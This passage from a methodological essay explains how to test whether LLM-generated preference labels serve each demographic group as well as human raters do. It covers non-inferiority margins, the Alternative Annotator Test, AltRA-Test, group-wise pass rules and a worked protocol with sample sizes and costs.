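and a 10-point margin takes about 230. Clustering raises these numbers a lot. If each rater makes 50 judgments and the intraclass correlation is 0.20, the 930 judgments become about 10,000, from 200 people.

The calculation also assumes that the labels fit both groups equally well. If they fit N two points worse, they can still pass with a 5-point margin, but only in a much larger study. The true difference is then only three points from the margin, so each group needs about 2,640 independent judgments.

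To avoid penalizing divided groups, researchers can compare the labels with a random member of the same group instead of comparing N with M. When two members judge each item, it scores 0 if both match the label, +0.5 if one does, and −1 if neither does. The average score equals the labels' agreement rate with members minus the rate at which members agree with each other. In the nine-to-one population, the average is +12 points for M (70% against 58%) and −28 points for N (30% against 58%).

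At 75% agreement, this comparison happens to need the same sample size. A 5-point margin requires about 465 items with two ratings each, or 930 judgments per group.

### Who should set the margin?

Statistics can rule out some margins, but they can't determine how much loss is acceptable. In non-inferiority drug trials, researchers usually keep the margin smaller than the existing drug's advantage over a placebo, because otherwise a new drug could pass without being any better than a placebo. For preference labels, the equivalent of a placebo is a coin toss, which matches half of any group's choices. Two members of N agree 58% of the time, so with a 10-point margin, labels that match only 48% of N's choices could pass. The margin for N has to be below 8 points, and a margin of 4 points would preserve half of the members' advantage over a coin toss.

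Below that ceiling, the choice of margin depends on the consequences of a wrong label. A 5-point loss means one more mismatch in every 20 judgments, which may be tolerable for recipes but not for advice about abuse. The developer shouldn't choose the margin alone, because it saves money by using synthetic labels, while the group's members are affected by the errors. Researchers could show people from each group some real mismatches and ask how many in 100 they would accept. Whoever decides should publish the margin before anyone sees the ratings. A 5-point margin requires four times as many judgments as a 10-point one, so there will be pressure to widen it later.

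### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test of whether a model can replace human annotators. It needs at least three annotators, and 50 to 100 items are often enough. The test works as follows:

1. Researchers hold out one annotator. On each item, they calculate what share of the remaining annotators gave the same answer as the model, and what share gave the same answer as the held-out person.
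2. They count how often the model does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the model. A tie counts for both.
3. They test whether the model's rate is higher than the person's rate minus a margin, $\varepsilon$. If it is, the model wins against that person.
4. They repeat this for every annotator, with a correction that limits the expected share of false wins to 5%.
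5. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

The last step lets a labeler pass even if it loses to every minority annotator. With six annotators from M and four from N, a labeler that beats everyone in M and nobody in N has a winning rate of 60% and passes. This could happen if N's members rated more carefully than M's, so that each member of N matched the other annotators better than the labeler did.

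A labeler that ignores N does even better. Suppose all six members of M choose A on every item, all four members of N choose B, and the label is always A. When researchers hold out someone from N, the label wins because it matches six of the nine remaining people and the held-out person matches three. When they hold out someone from M, the label and the person both match five of nine, and the margin counts the tie as a win for the label. The labeler therefore beats all ten annotators without matching any of N's choices. Calderon and colleagues prove more generally that a model that always gives the majority's answer does at least as well as every annotator on every item.

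Because minority opinions matter in subjective tasks, some researchers suggest giving more weight to annotators from minority groups, or to items that a single person flags. Weighting can change whether the labeler passes, but it still produces one result for everyone, and that result depends on the weights the researchers choose.

The margin matters at least as much. Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 when the human annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled and 0.1 when they are crowd workers, because replacing experts saves more money and effort. These margins are differences in how often one side does at least as well as the other, so 0.1 isn't a 10-point loss of agreement. When they tested four models on ten datasets, nearly every model passed on every dataset with $\varepsilon$ above 0.3, and nearly every model failed with $\varepsilon$ below 0.05.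 They accept any value that researchers can reasonably justify, but later studies may just copy a recommended one, as *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) did with 0.15.

MT-Bench, where experts chose between chatbots' answers, was the only dataset on which no model passed with any prompt. It is the dataset closest to preference labeling, but each expert judged only about 82 items on average, so the models may have failed partly because the test lacked power. The Alternative Annotator Test doesn't distinguish a failure from an inconclusive result.

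The test also needs many judgments from each person, whereas the best design for a subgroup panel collects few from each. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 annotators rate ten pairs each, which gave the individual tests too little power for the winning rate to be informative.

### AltRA-Test

*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for annotators to share items. The test requires at least three human ratings per item and doesn't use the raters' identities. In each of 300 rounds, it draws items at random with replacement, picks three human ratings for each, and copies each set of three with the model's label in place of one rating. It then calculates Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human sets and for the mixed ones.

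The margin adapts to how much people disagree. If $R_h$ is alpha among humans, the default margin for panels of three is

$$\varepsilon = 0.1 \times (1 - R_h)$$

so the model may increase disagreement by up to 10%. When human alpha is 0.60, the mixed panels' alpha may fall to 0.56, and when human alpha is 0.20, it may fall to 0.12. The model passes if alpha stays within the margin in at least 95% of rounds.

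Omar and colleagues chose the 10% figure using simulations in which they knew the right answers. With 200 items and four possible labels, 98% of the simulated models that were more accurate than people passed, compared with about 1% of those that were less accurate. With only two possible labels, the pass rate for the more accurate models fell to 82%. Their advice that about 100 items are often enough is therefore too optimistic for choices between two responses.

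They then tested 18 models on 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 model–dataset pairs (35%) with the default prompt and in 95 with each model's best prompt. However, trying up to five prompts on the same data also gives a bad labeler more chances to pass by luck. The outcome depended mostly on the task. Every model passed on star ratings of restaurant reviews, and none passed on how persuasive an argument was.

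A margin that grows with disagreement can become too wide. In the simulations, a model that gave random labels never passed when human alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2. It passed 6% to 12% of the time when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and 62% to 92% of the time when alpha was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. If alpha is lower, they suggest first collecting annotations with better agreement.

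For preferences, that advice may be impossible to follow. Members of N agree with each other 58% of the time, which gives an alpha of 0.16. If they disagree because their tastes differ, better instructions won't raise alpha. Most of the preference datasets for generated images, speech and video that Omar and colleagues used had an alpha below 0.2. For such groups, it is safer to compare agreement rates directly, with a margin much smaller than the amount by which members' agreement exceeds chance.

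### Testing the groups separately

AltRA-Test has the same weakness with minorities when it pools all annotators. Omar and colleagues simulated ten annotators in two groups with different views, split from nine and one to five and five. A model that followed the larger group usually passed, sometimes even when it made more random errors than people did. A model that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger one dominated, even when it made fewer random errors. The difference disappeared as the groups approached equal size.

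Two proposed variants are for developers who want to represent different views. The equivalence variant also fails a model that increases agreement by more than the margin, since such a model hides variation among people. This variant needs much more data. With a margin of 12.5%, a simulated model exactly as noisy as people passed only 7% of the time with 100 items and 52% with 300. It can't show whose views are missing, because a model that follows the majority but makes some random errors could leave overall agreement unchanged.

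The group-wise variant draws all three ratings from one group and runs the test once for each group. This addresses the problem directly, but it needs at least three ratings per item from every group. With eight non-overlapping groups, that means at least 24 ratings per item, or 4,800 for 200 items. Community Alignment has about ten people per shared prompt, which would be far too few.

DICES-350 has enough raters to test labelers within subgroups. In the section "Annotator Perspectives in Real Data" and its appendix, Omar and colleagues divided the raters into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models, each using its best prompt, passed with all the raters pooled, but only Gemma-3-12B also passed in every group. Gemini-3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among Latino raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed among Latino raters and in two other groups.

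Omar and colleagues conclude that group-wise testing exposed a misalignment with one group. That is possible, but the evidence is weak for several reasons:

- All the failures were narrow. Failing to show non-inferiority isn't proof of inferiority, just as failing to find a difference isn't proof of agreement.
- Latino raters had the highest agreement of the 13 groups (alpha of 0.25), which gave them the smallest margin.
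- The analysis used all 123 original raters, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues removed for poor work. None of the 19 was Latino, so careless ratings may have lowered agreement and widened the margin in other groups.
- Eight of the 13 groups had an alpha below the recommended minimum of 0.2, so passing in those groups means less.

The test also resamples items but not raters, so its result applies to the 22 Latino raters more than to Latino Americans in general. Researchers who want to generalize have to resample raters too.

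### Combining the groups' results

Researchers who test each group still need a rule for the overall verdict. The safest is that every group must pass. This rule needs no correction for false acceptance. If the labels are unacceptable for one group, they have at most a 5% chance of passing that group's test, so their chance of passing all the tests can't be higher. (Researchers do need a correction if they also want to announce which individual groups the labels passed in.)

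Good labelers often fail when they must pass in every group. If a good labeler has a 90% chance of passing in each of eight independent groups, its chance of passing in all of them is 43% (0.9⁸). With 80% power per group, the chance is 17%. An 80% chance overall requires about 97% power per group. With a 5-point margin, that takes about 1,900 judgments per group, roughly double the 930 needed for 80% power.

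Two other rules are looser. A worst-group rule accepts the labels if the lowest group estimate is within the margin, and an average rule applies one non-inferiority test to the mean of all the groups. The table shows how often a labeler would pass under each rule, assuming eight independent groups, 75% agreement and a 5-point margin.

| True loss | Every group, 930 judgments each | Every group, 1,900 judgments each | Lowest estimate, 930 each | Average, 930 each |
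|---|---|---|---|---|
| None in any group | 17% | 80% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 5 points in one group | 1% | 4% | 48% | Nearly 100% |
| 20 points in one group | 0% | 0% | 0% | 97% |

The average rule accepts a labeler that fits one group 20 points worse, because the loss lowers the mean by only 2.5 points. Weighting by population makes this worse for small groups, since a 50-point loss in a group with 2% of the population lowers the average by only one point. The lowest-estimate rule catches large losses but passes a labeler right at the margin almost half the time. Researchers can fix that by using each group's lower confidence limit instead of its estimate, which is the same as requiring every group to pass.

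Sometimes no labeler can satisfy that rule. In the nine-to-one population, a labeler that always chooses A fails in group N, and one that always chooses B fails in group M. A coin toss agrees with members of each group 50% of the time, which is 8 points less often than they agree with each other. With a 5-point margin, no single set of labels can pass in both groups. A better model wouldn't help, so the developer would have to use separate labels for each group, store the share of each group that prefers each response, or decide openly whose preferences to follow.

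### A complete protocol for one labeler

Suppose a developer wants one model, with one prompt, to label pairs of responses for an American assistant. The developer has chosen eight groups that don't overlap. Before testing, it records the exact version of the model, its settings, and the kinds of prompts the labels will cover.

In the pilot, 30 people from every group each judge 20 pairs. The developer uses these ratings to choose between three versions of the labeling prompt, estimate how much raters differ, and find topics on which groups disagree. Religion and race turn out to be contested, and together they make up a fifth of ordinary prompts. The developer then freezes the prompt and excludes the pilot ratings from the final test, because it chose the prompt that scored best on them.

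The developer and representatives of the eight groups then agree on two margins and publish them. To pass, the labels must meet both margins for every group. Their rate of agreement with a group's members can be at most 5 percentage points below the members' rate of agreement with each other overall, and at most 10 points below it on religion and race. The developer and representatives also check that members of every group agree with each other often enough that labels chosen by coin toss would fail both margins.

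The pilot suggests that members of a typical group agree with each other 65% of the time and that the labels match 70% of their choices. The developer plans for up to two rounds of recruitment, so it tests at a one-sided 2.5% level in each round to keep each group's total chance of a false pass at or below 5%. For an 80% chance that all eight groups pass overall in the first round, each group needs about 630 independent judgments. With 20 judgments per person and an intraclass correlation of 0.10, that becomes about 1,830. The developer recruits 100 people per group, who make 2,000 judgments, which leaves a little room for removals. Two people from each group judge each of 1,000 new pairs. At 67 cents a judgment and $5 a person for screening, the 16,000 judgments cost about $14,700.

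The first round might produce these overall results:

| Group | Labels match members | Members match each other | Difference | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest of six groups | 69% | 65% | +4 | −1 to +9 | Passed |
| Group G | 61% | 63% | −2 | −8 to +4 | Inconclusive |
| Group H | 50% | 64% | −14 | −21 to −7 | Failed |

The labels also pass on religion and race for every group except H. For group G, the developer recruits 200 more people, as planned, to judge new pairs. With all 300 people, the difference is −1 point and the interval runs from −4 to +2, so the labels pass for G. If the interval had still included −5, the developer would have published a verdict of "inconclusive", and the labels would not have passed for G.

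Adding more raters won't make the labels pass for group H, because the whole interval is below the margin. The developer should look for a pattern in the mismatches. If H prefers gentler wording and the labels rank blunt answers higher, revising the labeler's prompt might fix the problem. If H and another group have opposite preferences, the developer can buy human labels for the affected prompts or keep separate labels for each group. It shouldn't widen the margin, merge H with another group or drop H. Until the labels pass a new test, the developer can't claim that they work for all eight groups and shouldn't use them to train an assistant that will serve H.

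The old ratings can help revise the prompt, but the final test needs new pairs and preferably new raters. Otherwise, the developer could keep revising the prompt until it happened to fit the old ratings. All eight groups need retesting, because a change that improves results for group H could worsen them for the others.

Smaller changes don't always require a new panel. Suppose the provider updates the model, and the developer runs both versions on 10,000 ordinary pairs. If 2% of the labels change, no group's overall agreement rate can move by more than 2 points. The six groups that passed in the first round had lower limits of −1 or better, so their limits could fall only to −3, which is still within the 5-point margin. Group G's limit of −4 could fall to −6, so G needs a new test. The developer should make the same comparison separately for religion and race, where the labels may have changed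 more, and repeat the comparison after any change to the prompt or settings. If people start using the assistant for different kinds of questions, the developer should run a new pilot.
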